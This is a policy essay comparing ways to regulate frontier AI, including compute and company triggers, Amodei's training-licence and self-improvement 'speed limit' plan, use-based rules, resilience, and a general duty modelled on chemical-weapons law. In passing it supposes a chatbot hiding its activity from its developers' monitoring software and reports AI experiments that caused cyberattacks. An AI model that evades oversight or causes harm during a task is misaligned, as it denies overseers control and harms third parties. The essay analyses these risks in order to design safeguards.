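The main weakness of a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to improve models without much more training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed an earlier frontier bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make o1 reason before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it had more time to reason. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. The present state laws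 also do not count the operations a model performs while answering questions.

Even training compute can be hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include operations used to generate artificial training data or wasted on a failed run. They also imagine a developer using a covered model to discover a more efficient design, so that its next model might be more capable and still fall below the threshold. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* warns that strict duties would tempt developers to count compute in ways that keep them under the threshold. Many bank customers similarly split large payments into smaller ones because US banks must report transactions above $10,000.

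Cheaper computing would also push ordinary models past a fixed threshold. If the cost halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in six years. The revenue test would spare smaller companies most of the burden. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, which could keep the threshold current, but only if the legislature passes them.

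A capability threshold targets the danger more directly. If tests showed that Quill's model could guide a novice through making a weapon, the law would apply to Quill whatever the model's size. But to find every developer like Quill, a government would have to require tests of many small models, most of them harmless, and the tests would have to be reliable.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think one of the main purposes of a frontier law is to help governments learn about dangerous properties before they appear, which a law can't do if it applies only after someone has found them. The state laws partly avoid this problem by using compute to decide which developers must look for dangerous capabilities. The safeguards their frameworks require then depend on what the developers find.

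Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead use a *company trigger*, also called an entity-based trigger. The law might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. It could then cover all of the company's conduct, including how it protects secret algorithms and whether it watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. This trigger does not determine how strict the duties should be.

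A company trigger would cover o1-mini, because the law could apply to everything OpenAI develops. The state laws would not cover it, despite their revenue test, because a company's framework only has to cover models above the compute threshold. A company trigger would still miss Quill, however dangerous its virology model was. It might also cover a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software, unless the drafters defined the relevant spending carefully.

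The company trigger looks like the best of the three for addressing loss of control, which may depend on how a developer trains and uses its models internally. It is less suitable for weapons misuse, because a small company or one person with a downloaded model could create the danger. A legislature could add a capability threshold for specialised biological models, but it would then have to accept some testing of small developers' models.

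### Safety rules that companies write themselves

The state laws let each developer decide which capabilities are dangerous and what to do about them. This is reasonable because nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, developers know their own models better than any official does, and detailed technical rules would soon go out of date. The attorney general can also sue a company that breaks the promises in its published framework.

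But a company can change those promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. The state laws do not forbid such a change. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. After that, the attorney general can enforce only the new version.

The laws also give companies a reason to promise little, since a firm commitment is easier to break than a vague one. Publishing the change lets employees, customers and journalists object, which may sometimes persuade a company to reconsider, but that is a weak safeguard against a risk that could kill millions of people. A stronger law would set minimum standards that a developer could not remove by itself.

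### A law that could stop training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now proposes a much stronger law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes detailed rules under which developers would have to assess every frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Outside evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors keep examiners inside banks. The government could block a release or stop a training run, but would have to follow a defined procedure so that its decisions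 were not arbitrary or secret.

An agency would control the pace of development by blocking any model that reached a capability threshold before its developer had matching safety and security measures. In September, Amodei had also suggested limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh thinks the plan comes close to a licence to train.

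A licence of this kind would put a burden on frontier developers similar to the one US law puts on builders of nuclear reactors, while the spam filter could still be sold freely. Someone who accepts the ruin argument could therefore support Amodei's plan without wanting a general precautionary regime. The plan would also fix the main weakness of the state laws, which is that a company can relax its most important safety standards on its own. But it would rely much more heavily on capability tests than those laws do.

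The speed limit is meant for *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI model helps build a better one. Suppose the first model takes 180 days to build and each model halves the time needed for the next. The intervals would be 180, 90, 45 days and so on, and all the models, however many there were, would arrive within 360 days. Regulators would have almost no time to examine the later ones.

Amodei would require developers to wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and has recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. A 60-day wait would limit a developer to about six models a year that are each built with the help of the one before, and a 90-day wait would limit it to about four. The rule would do little about a very large jump from one model to the next.

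Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), though Amodei said the company may lengthen it. A 14-day wait would allow about 26 links in the chain. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. Amodei said the delay helped the company move people to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If so, even a short delay can be useful.

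The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days to commercial pressure. A company that waits alone risks losing customers and investors to competitors that don't wait. This is a good argument for legally requiring the wait, because even a company head who believes in a long wait has not imposed one on his own business.

But a US law would not bind developers in other countries. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic would make that decision itself, and it has already dropped one commitment to pause.

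### Whether the rules protect the biggest companies

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. Large companies can gain from strict rules because compliance has fixed costs. A compliance department that costs $5 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $5 billion but 10% at one that earns $50 million. The larger company might gladly pay if the rule drove out its smaller competitors.

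The state laws largely avoid this by exempting smaller companies from the expensive duties, so Northgate has to pay for the framework and the audit but Quill doesn't. Sacks has a better case against a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that the bill sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws, and that Sacks warned it would eventually cover much smaller AI startups. But he also said that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. His complaint is that the bill covers too many companies, which drafters could fix with a higher threshold or a revenue test.

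A licence to train would be harder to defend. Even if the law exempted every small company, a company that grew large enough to challenge Anthropic would need an agency's approval to train its best models. The agency's officials would probably have learned much of what they knew from the established companies. A delay in approval might bankrupt a newcomer with only one model, while Anthropic could survive on its existing sales.

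Some parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic, though. Parekh reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company looking only for protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. The waiting period would also set back the leading developer most, since it has the strongest model to use in developing the next one.

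Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he discussed Amodei's September proposals, questioned whether the AI industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In his November plan, Amodei partly addressed these concerns by asking Congress to act and proposing that an agency have the power to stop training. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal the same day, calling for shared limits on AI capabilities, but Parekh notes that it included no role for government and no means of enforcement. Amodei's plan has both, but it could still protect Anthropic if the agency had to depend on the companies it regulated for tests and experts.

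## The case for regulating uses and relying on existing law

Some critics oppose both a general precautionary regime and special rules for frontier models, arguing that a model harms nobody until someone uses it. They want medical regulators to oversee AI in medicine, bank supervisors to oversee it in banking, and courts to handle the injuries that follow. They also want governments to make hospitals, power grids and laboratories harder to attack.

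A *use-based* rule applies to what people do with a technology. The United States took this approach to gene editing. In the 1980s, policymakers considered regulating the technology itself but decided to leave its applications to existing agencies. In *AI Testing and Evaluation* (Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz), a Microsoft podcast, the bioethicist Alta Charo defends that choice by distinguishing hazards from risks. An edit that changes the wrong gene is always a hazard, but the risk depends on the application and is much greater in a patient who will carry the change for life.

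Use-based rules can still require approval before a product is sold. New drugs need it, while most familiar foods can go straight to market, and officials step in only if a problem appears. But for some products, it is unclear which agency is responsible. When scientists edited mosquitoes so that they could not transmit dengue fever, officials took a while to agree whether to treat the change as a veterinary drug or as pest control. A general-purpose model could raise the same question among far more agencies.

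Britain relies, more strangely, on copyright law. In September 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country had effectively banned superintelligence already, because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there and Britain lacks the energy and data centres anyway. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*. But copyright law exists to protect authors, so a developer that paid for all its training data could presumably comply with it and still build a very dangerous model. The law also does little about models trained abroad.

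### Rules for harms nobody has seen

Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues that uncertainty about AI is a reason to doubt precautionary rules. Risk management means identifying possible harms, estimating how likely they are and reducing them to an acceptable level. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) thinks this probably works for older "symbolic" AI, which engineers built on precise models. Generative models can produce an almost endless variety of outputs, and people use them in organisations that are also hard to predict. A regulator cannot prevent a harm that nobody can foresee. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) applies this criticism to the EU AI Act, which sorts applications by the risk officials expect from them.

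Howell's favourite example, in AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), is the old law that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor car. Lawmakers knew about runaway horses, so they limited cars to walking pace, although a trained driver could control a car better than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag rather than to judge a car's speed. According to AEI, this meant more people were hurt after the law was repealed.

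Howell would prefer rules for specific uses, with liability and insurance to deal with harms nobody predicted. In an interview, *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), she adds that society should bear some of the risk because everyone stands to benefit. She also cites a count of 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number given how many people used the technology.

Howell's objection also applies to her own alternative. Someone writing a rule for AI in medicine has to guess what might go wrong, and an insurer has to put a price on it. Insurance works well for car accidents, which are numerous and mostly independent, but one event that killed millions could bankrupt every insurer involved. The incident count is no more reassuring, because a tail risk may produce no incidents until the disaster happens. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns. That is reasonable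 for harms such as libel by a chatbot, but not for a pandemic. She is more convincing when she argues that safety certificates based on a checklist of familiar hazards could make people trust a model too much.

### The stigma argument

Special rules might also damage a technology's reputation. In *Lessons for New Technologies*, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that regulators, sensational news coverage and activists have stigmatised biotechnology, nanotechnology and other new technologies that are at least as safe as existing ones. He would reject the precautionary principle, forbid discrimination against products because of how companies make them, and offer voluntary government certification of safety tests.

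A special approval process could make customers think a product is dangerous. Shops might then stop selling it, and politicians might respond to the public's fear with more rules. Similarly, a hospital might avoid a frontier AI model because the law associates such models with catastrophe, and choose a weaker one that misses more tumours.

Marchant's rule against discrimination would count against process-based triggers such as a compute threshold, but would be easier to square with a capability threshold.

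The stigma argument assumes that the new product is about as safe as the old one, which people dispute about frontier AI. It is also hard to tell whether a law caused public fear or resulted from it, a problem that also arises with modified crops. The state frontier laws seem unlikely to create much stigma anyway, because they don't require a warning label and few customers will read the documents they make developers publish.

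### Resilience

Marchant and Stevens offer a more constructive alternative in *Resilience*. They argue that risk analysis and precaution have struggled with emerging technologies, largely because nobody can predict the realistic risks. They recommend more *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Governments might, for example, stockpile emergency supplies or prepare backup rules that take effect if something goes wrong. Marchant and Stevens would still keep advance precautions, which resilience measures "cannot and should not" replace entirely, according to a summary from the ASU College of Law.

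The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this idea to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central". They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation. They also think institutions need serious reform to cope with it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when an attacker has one.

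Narayanan and Kapoor oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear inspectors can monitor enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to replace. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government determined to stop the spread would need ever more intrusive controls. Nonproliferation would also leave everyone dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect thousands of products, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. If someone leaked a model's weights, the main defence would fail at once.

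The best evidence for this approach comes from computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. The response was to pay people who reported flaws, build safer browsers and fix software faster, while computers and the internet stayed open to everyone. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed human experts for years. Anyone can download these tools, but defenders have benefited greatly because they have better access than attackers to the systems being tested.

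This experience is encouraging for cyberattacks of a familiar size. It is weaker evidence about biological attacks, because nobody can distribute a new vaccine as quickly as a software fix, which a company can send to millions of computers overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that attackers had the advantage for a while, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are still poorly defended.

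The November essay contains little about particular rules, but Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly precise about them in *AI as Normal Technology* and in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026).

| Measure | Kapoor and Narayanan's view |
|---|---|
| Transparency duties, audits, incident reporting, and legal protection for whistleblowers and safety researchers | Support |
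| Voluntary testing before release | Fairly modest, and could give defenders time to prepare |
| Export controls on chips | A modest step, but does little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading |
| Encouraging open releases of model weights | Support cautiously, since it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control |
| Licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on publishing weights | Oppose |

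They could therefore accept much of what the three state frontier laws require, but would object to Amodei's plan for an agency that could stop a training run. They think such a measure needs an especially strong justification because it restricts people before any harm has occurred and falls on companies that built a tool rather than the criminals who misuse it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes one of the assumptions behind this position. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that governments can give risks low priority on this basis, because research might just as easily show that the danger is real, and might do so too late.

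Resilience also has to be built before it can protect anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested", and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". These shortcomings are a good reason to spend more on resilience, but not to rely on it in the meantime.

### Why old tools fit new models badly

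Relying on existing law works only if its regulatory tools work on new models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) found that many regulatory tools don't carry over easily. Regulators designed them for *task-specific AI*, which developers train for one job, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. *General-purpose AI* learns broad patterns from huge amounts of data, and other people then adapt it to jobs its developer may never have considered.

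An auditor can test a loan model by comparing its predictions with what borrowers did, but can't make such a comparison for a model that writes children's stories, drafts contracts and fixes software. High scores on general tests may not predict how well the model does a real job, and its behaviour may change when another company fine-tunes it after the audit.

Different uses of task-specific AI also tend to raise similar concerns. A hiring model and a loan model can both discriminate, so one set of principles can cover both. General-purpose AI raises questions about copyright, libel and biological weapons as well, and experts in one of these fields may know nothing about the others.

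Liability also becomes harder to establish. Courts usually hold companies responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, so a telephone maker would not usually be liable for a robbery that criminals planned by phone. If one company builds a model, another fine-tunes it and a third puts it into a product, a court may need years to work out who caused an injury.

These findings weaken the claim that existing law is enough, but Wang and colleagues still prefer to regulate uses and consequences. They consider compute and similar measures poor proxies for danger. They would base rules on technical features only if technology-neutral rules have proved impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

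They give catastrophic harm as an example of a danger that may justify such a rule, so a frontier law could pass their test. They want evidence that the harm is plausible, but acknowledge that catastrophes often have little or no historical data. Supporters of precaution face the same problem of deciding how much evidence to demand.

### A vaccine, a weapon and an order for DNA

Suppose a company sells a model that predicts how changes to a virus would affect its spread and its ability to escape immunity. A vaccine maker uses the predictions to design a vaccine that keeps working as the virus mutates, while an attacker uses them to design a more dangerous virus.

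Use-based rules would put their heaviest burden on the vaccine maker and might reach the attacker only after the catastrophe had begun. The medicines regulator would require years of trials before anyone could sell the vaccine, while the attacker would not apply to any regulator. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, but the police can stop it only if they learn of the plot. If they don't, the first warning may be a hospital full of patients, and by then neither a prison sentence nor a lawsuit will stop the virus spreading.

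The best reply is that a biological design cannot infect anyone until someone turns it into a living organism. Wang and colleagues describe a *risk chain* that runs from a malicious intention to a biological idea, then to genetic data, a living organism and finally its release. AI helps most with the early steps, which mainly require information. To make the organism, the attacker needs laboratory equipment, skill and materials, which may include synthetic DNA ordered from a supplier. Governments could require every supplier to check each order for dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer has a legitimate reason to want them. Suppliers would then refuse the attacker's order while delaying the vaccine maker's only briefly.

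DNA screening would solve a problem that compute thresholds cannot. Quill, the small company with a virology model, falls outside all three state laws, but its customers would still have to get their DNA somewhere. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out more generally that AI models must often connect to other resources to carry out a task. Screening would work equally well against someone using a stolen model, a foreign model or no AI at all, which is partly why Kapoor and Narayanan recommend it.

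According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), the US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening. This requirement would miss most people planning a biological attack, because few of them will have federal research grants. Closing the gap would take a new law covering all suppliers. That law would itself be precautionary, but the burden would be small and would fall on the suppliers whose products could be used in an attack.

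Screening could still fail. Wang and colleagues warn that AI might find ways to make weapons from easily available materials, or help design pathogens that evade current safeguards. A supplier that checks orders only against a list of known threats could miss a new one, the same problem Howell sees in risk management.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests combining defences with rules for models by judging whether a capability is acceptable according to how well society can withstand its misuse. A model that could help design a virus would be safer to release after governments had made DNA screening work. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, similarly wants governments to build defences during "adaptation buffers", the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. She notes that a task that needs a world-class computing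 cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. To use that time well, somebody has to notice the capability in the first frontier model that has it and warn the people who run the defences. Testing and reporting duties for frontier developers could provide that warning.

### Harm before anyone uses the product

Loss of control has no obvious equivalent of the DNA supplier. In 2025, the Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* could still argue that the severe harms people feared from AI did not differ in kind from familiar internet harms. In the summer of 2026, AI companies' own experiments led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. Computer break-ins are a familiar harm, but the companies had not meant to attack anyone.

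In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress that the models involved had not yet been released. No hospital or bank was using them, so a regulator that supervised AI in medicine or finance would have had no reason to examine them. MacCarthy and Beier want legal safeguards for the development process itself.

Supporters of use-based rules can answer that running an experiment is also a use, and that a company should pay for the damage its software does, whether or not it has customers. Compensation may be enough after a break-in, but no company could pay for a catastrophe, even if strict liability required it to pay without proof of fault. To prevent such accidents, a government would have to set conditions for risky experiments inside AI companies, and those conditions would amount to special rules for frontier developers.

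## The case for a general duty with specific rules beneath it

Legislators could put AI developers under a general duty to prevent serious harm and add specific rules for the hazards they already understand. The rules would specify what a company must do about biological weapons, for example, and the duty would cover whatever the rules had missed. Use-based rules did not cover the company experiments that led to cyberattacks in the summer of 2026, but a general duty would have.

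### How the Chemical Weapons Convention does it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, already works this way. Under its *general-purpose criterion*, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Because the criterion doesn't depend on the chemical's formula, the treaty allows chlorine for treating water but not in a bomb, and it already prohibits using newly invented poisons as weapons.

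Inspectors could not work from that definition alone, because they would have to ask about the purpose of every chemical in every factory. The treaty therefore has three lists, called schedules, which states use to decide what to declare and inspectors use to decide where to look. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with mainly military uses, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover those that could serve as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* limits Schedule 1 chemicals to pharmaceutical, research, medical and protective purposes. It also mentions lighter duties for some organic chemicals that are not on any of the lists.

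The Novichok nerve agents tested this arrangement. The Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War, but they were not on any of the treaty's schedules in March 2018, when an attacker in Salisbury, England, used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia. According to the text of the later amendment, published by the Government of Canada, the treaty's inspectors confirmed in April 2018 the identity of a toxic chemical "that is unscheduled".

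The attack broke the convention anyway, because attempted murder is not a permitted purpose. The gap in the schedules affected only the declarations and inspections, which are particularly strict for Schedule 1 chemicals, as Costanzi Research explains. On 27 November 2019, member states voted to add the Novichoks to the schedules, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

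It was the first change to the lists in the treaty's history. Britain blamed Russia for the attack, and Russia denied responsibility. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia at first objected to the proposal from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States to list the Novichoks, and changed its position only after other states accepted its own proposal to list further chemicals. If the ban had depended on the lists, Novichoks would have stayed legal for those 27 months, and the country accused of using one could have bargained over when they became illegal.

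But the convention did not prevent the attack. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, asks whether the amendment solved the convention's deeper problems with compliance or "only temporarily masked" them. Lengthening the list does little to stop a state that is willing to hide a weapon.

The people who made Novichoks knew about them, so the case shows that a general ban can cover a hazard that its owner knows about but the drafters left off their list. It is weaker evidence about hazards that nobody knows about. AI developers will often know about a hazard before officials do, because they see their test results first.

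But a ban based on purpose would not work for all AI risks. Nobody intends an AI system to escape its developer's control, and Northgate, the imaginary company with a large chatbot, means no harm by selling it. A duty on AI developers would have to cover harm they should anticipate and prevent, which is much harder to judge than whether someone who put nerve agent on a door handle had a peaceful purpose.

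### A duty for AI developers

British MPs have proposed something like this for AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that five "interlocking" approaches may be necessary, including a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. It adds that each approach has limitations on its own. Quill, the imaginary company whose small virology model falls outside the state frontier laws, helps show why.

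| Approach | What it could do about Quill's model | A weakness if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted rules for known risks | Require tests, if the rules covered small biological models | Somebody has to think of the hazard first |
| A duty on developers to prevent harm | Require precautions even if no rule covered the model | Quill may not know which precautions are enough |
| Digital rights with protections and remedies | Let injured people claim against Quill | Much of the help comes after the injury |
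| Criminal penalties for misuse | Punish an attacker who used the model | No effect on accidents, or on attackers who expect to escape or die |
| International cooperation and a convention | Extend similar rules to a Quill based abroad | Slow to negotiate, and some countries may not join |

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, so it would be starting almost from nothing. Its AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator and relies on companies' cooperation. The committee warns that this arrangement does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee lists ten gaps in all, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

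Without that power, officials who believed a company was breaking the general duty might have to wait until harm occurred and then prosecute. For a catastrophe, that would be little better than relying on the criminal law.

The committee also notes that US and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and do so outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could make the duty a condition of selling AI there, but a developer that offers its model as a free download may have no British sales to lose.

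It makes sense to put the duty on developers. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses are often in a worse position to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

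The government has so far offered principles. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI policy should rest on human control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good", according to a transcript published by the business committee's chair (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham called these principles the start of a conversation before Britain's presidency of the G20, so they are not yet binding.

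### Turning principles into rules

A general duty to prevent harm leaves open which tests a developer should run. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes filling in such details gradually. Governments would first require developers to follow broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor companies' compliance, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. As people learned what worked, regulators would replace some principles with specific rules, for example by requiring every developer to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol.

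Schuett and colleagues describe the same trade-off between durability and clarity as Koops, and add that specific rules encourage box-ticking while principles cost more to enforce. Each requirement can become specific at its own pace, and some could be rules from the start. A requirement to protect model weights from theft might be one of these, since computer security is an established profession, but nobody has comparable experience of detecting whether a model is deceiving its developer.

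The three state frontier laws resemble the beginning of this process, but they let developers decide what goes in their safety frameworks. Under a binding principle, a regulator could object that a company's promises were too weak. The EU has gone further than the states, with a code of practice that spells out the AI Act's broader duties for general-purpose models.

The proposal depends on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues list:

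- the risks are poorly understood and change quickly
- many safety practices are still immature
- developers are best placed to improve those practices
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest
- regulators have limited expertise and information
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules
- developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

They accept that a law with more rules might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong. The last assumption is reasonable for Northgate, which can afford a legal department, but much less so for Quill, which has thirty employees. A general duty could therefore burden small companies more than its simple wording suggests, unless it applied only to large developers or to models with dangerous capabilities.

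One advantage of starting with principles is that they would apply while regulators are still drafting specific rules. A new rule might take eighteen months, and at the pace the UN panel reported, the complexity of the tasks AI can do would double two to five times in that period. The ban on chemical weapons similarly applied to Novichoks before they were added to the treaty's schedules.

### Whether a company could obey the duty

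One objection is that "prevent harm" is too vague to obey or enforce. Rough (2026) points out in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that researchers still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A judge deciding whether Northgate had done enough would probably hear respectable experts on both sides.

British employers have nevertheless worked under a vague duty since 1974. The Health and Safety at Work Act requires them to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and official codes of practice supply much of the detail. If prosecutors show that an employer ignored a relevant code, the employer must show that it met the duty another way. A company can follow the code and be fairly confident it is obeying the law, or do something different and be ready to defend it.

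The same arrangement would be harder to apply to AI because the worst hazards may be ones the rules don't list. Suppose the rules require Northgate to test its chatbot for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The chatbot passes both tests, but Northgate's engineers notice that it sometimes hides what it is doing from their monitoring software. If obeying the rules is a complete defence, Northgate can release the chatbot anyway, and the general duty adds nothing. If it is no defence, Northgate can obey every rule and still not know whether the release is legal.

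A sensible compromise would make following the rules a defence only for the hazards they address. Northgate would be safe from prosecution over biological weapons, but would have to report the hidden activity and deal with it before release. That alone would reward a company for not looking for other hazards, so the law would also have to require developers to search for new ones. Nobody can specify exactly how thorough such a search should be, so some vagueness would remain, though much less than in a law that contained only the general duty.

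US workplace law avoids part of the problem by limiting its general duty to "recognized hazards". A similar duty for AI would cover the chatbot's hidden activity once the engineers had noticed it, but not a danger that neither the company nor its industry had recognised.

### Whether a regulator could fill in the details

Government officials must write the specific rules and judge the companies that follow only the principles. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise but can still judge what companies do, which is plausible up to a point. An official who could not design a test for biological misuse might still notice that one company's tests were much weaker than its competitors'. But comparison would not help if all the companies were equally careless, and competition could make them all careless.

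Britain's AI Security Institute has specialists but no power to compel companies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators are responsible for some AI harms, but no single body coordinates them. Parliament could give the institute legal powers, but companies might then be less open with it. Parliament could instead create a new regulator, but it would compete with the institute and the AI companies for the same few experts. Until one of these bodies was ready, developers would decide for themselves what the duty meant.

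### Making developers pay afterwards

Strict liability would avoid much of this difficulty. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model bill under which the developer of a frontier model would pay for any catastrophe the model caused, however careful the developer had been. The developer, rather than a regulator, would have to decide which precautions were reasonable, and would have a strong financial reason to get it right.

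The bill places a general obligation only on developers of general-purpose models that are trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. It exempts startups, universities and businesses that only use the models. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could add up the harm over twelve months, so the bill would cover some gradual disasters that the state laws' "single incident" wording seems to exclude. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its model acted on its own, or use contracts to make its customers pay.

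A developer that published a model's weights would also be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by other people's versions of it. If Quill built its virology model from a free model above the threshold, the original developer might have to pay. That would make companies think harder before publishing weights, but the "reasonably foreseeable" test would bring back some of the uncertainty that strict liability is supposed to remove.

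Liability gives companies the weakest incentive to prevent the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose Northgate is worth $10 billion and could halve a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe by spending $50 million. The safeguard would reduce Northgate's expected losses by at most $5 million, so on purely financial grounds Northgate would not buy it. If the catastrophe would kill three million people, and a court valued each life at $10 million, the same safeguard would be worth $15 billion to society. Liability would work much better for an accident that killed 100 people, since Northgate could pay the $1 billion in full.

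Insurance would not close this gap, since the Future of Life Institute itself argues that no insurer could absorb such a loss. The institute's bill would be useful alongside rules that apply before release, but it would not adequately replace them.

### What one group of experts expected to work

In January and February 2025, researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, asked 24 US-based specialists in AI technology and policy which legal measures might make developers reduce the risk of catastrophe (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). The specialists evaluated 11 categories of measures over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants give their opinions, see how the rest of the group answered and then reconsider.

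The group considered most of the categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and became more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. It rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks highest. It considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI among the least promising. It also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

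These results count against a strong general duty with compulsory rules, at least as something Congress might pass soon. But only 24 people responded, and they did so before any state had passed a frontier AI law and before the accidents of 2026. About seventeen months after they responded, Illinois enacted a mandatory audit. The ratings also combine how likely a measure is to pass with how well it would work, and a measure that is unlikely to pass could still be the one that would prevent a disaster.

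The measures the experts favoured could form the specific layer beneath a general duty. Romanosky and colleagues suggest well-structured disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for dangers, and neither needs a new federal regulator. Companies could also develop voluntary standards, which officials could later make compulsory if they worked. Until then, a general duty would give companies a reason to take those standards seriously, because a developer that ignored them would have to explain to a court what it had done instead.

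## The points of disagreement, set out in a simple model

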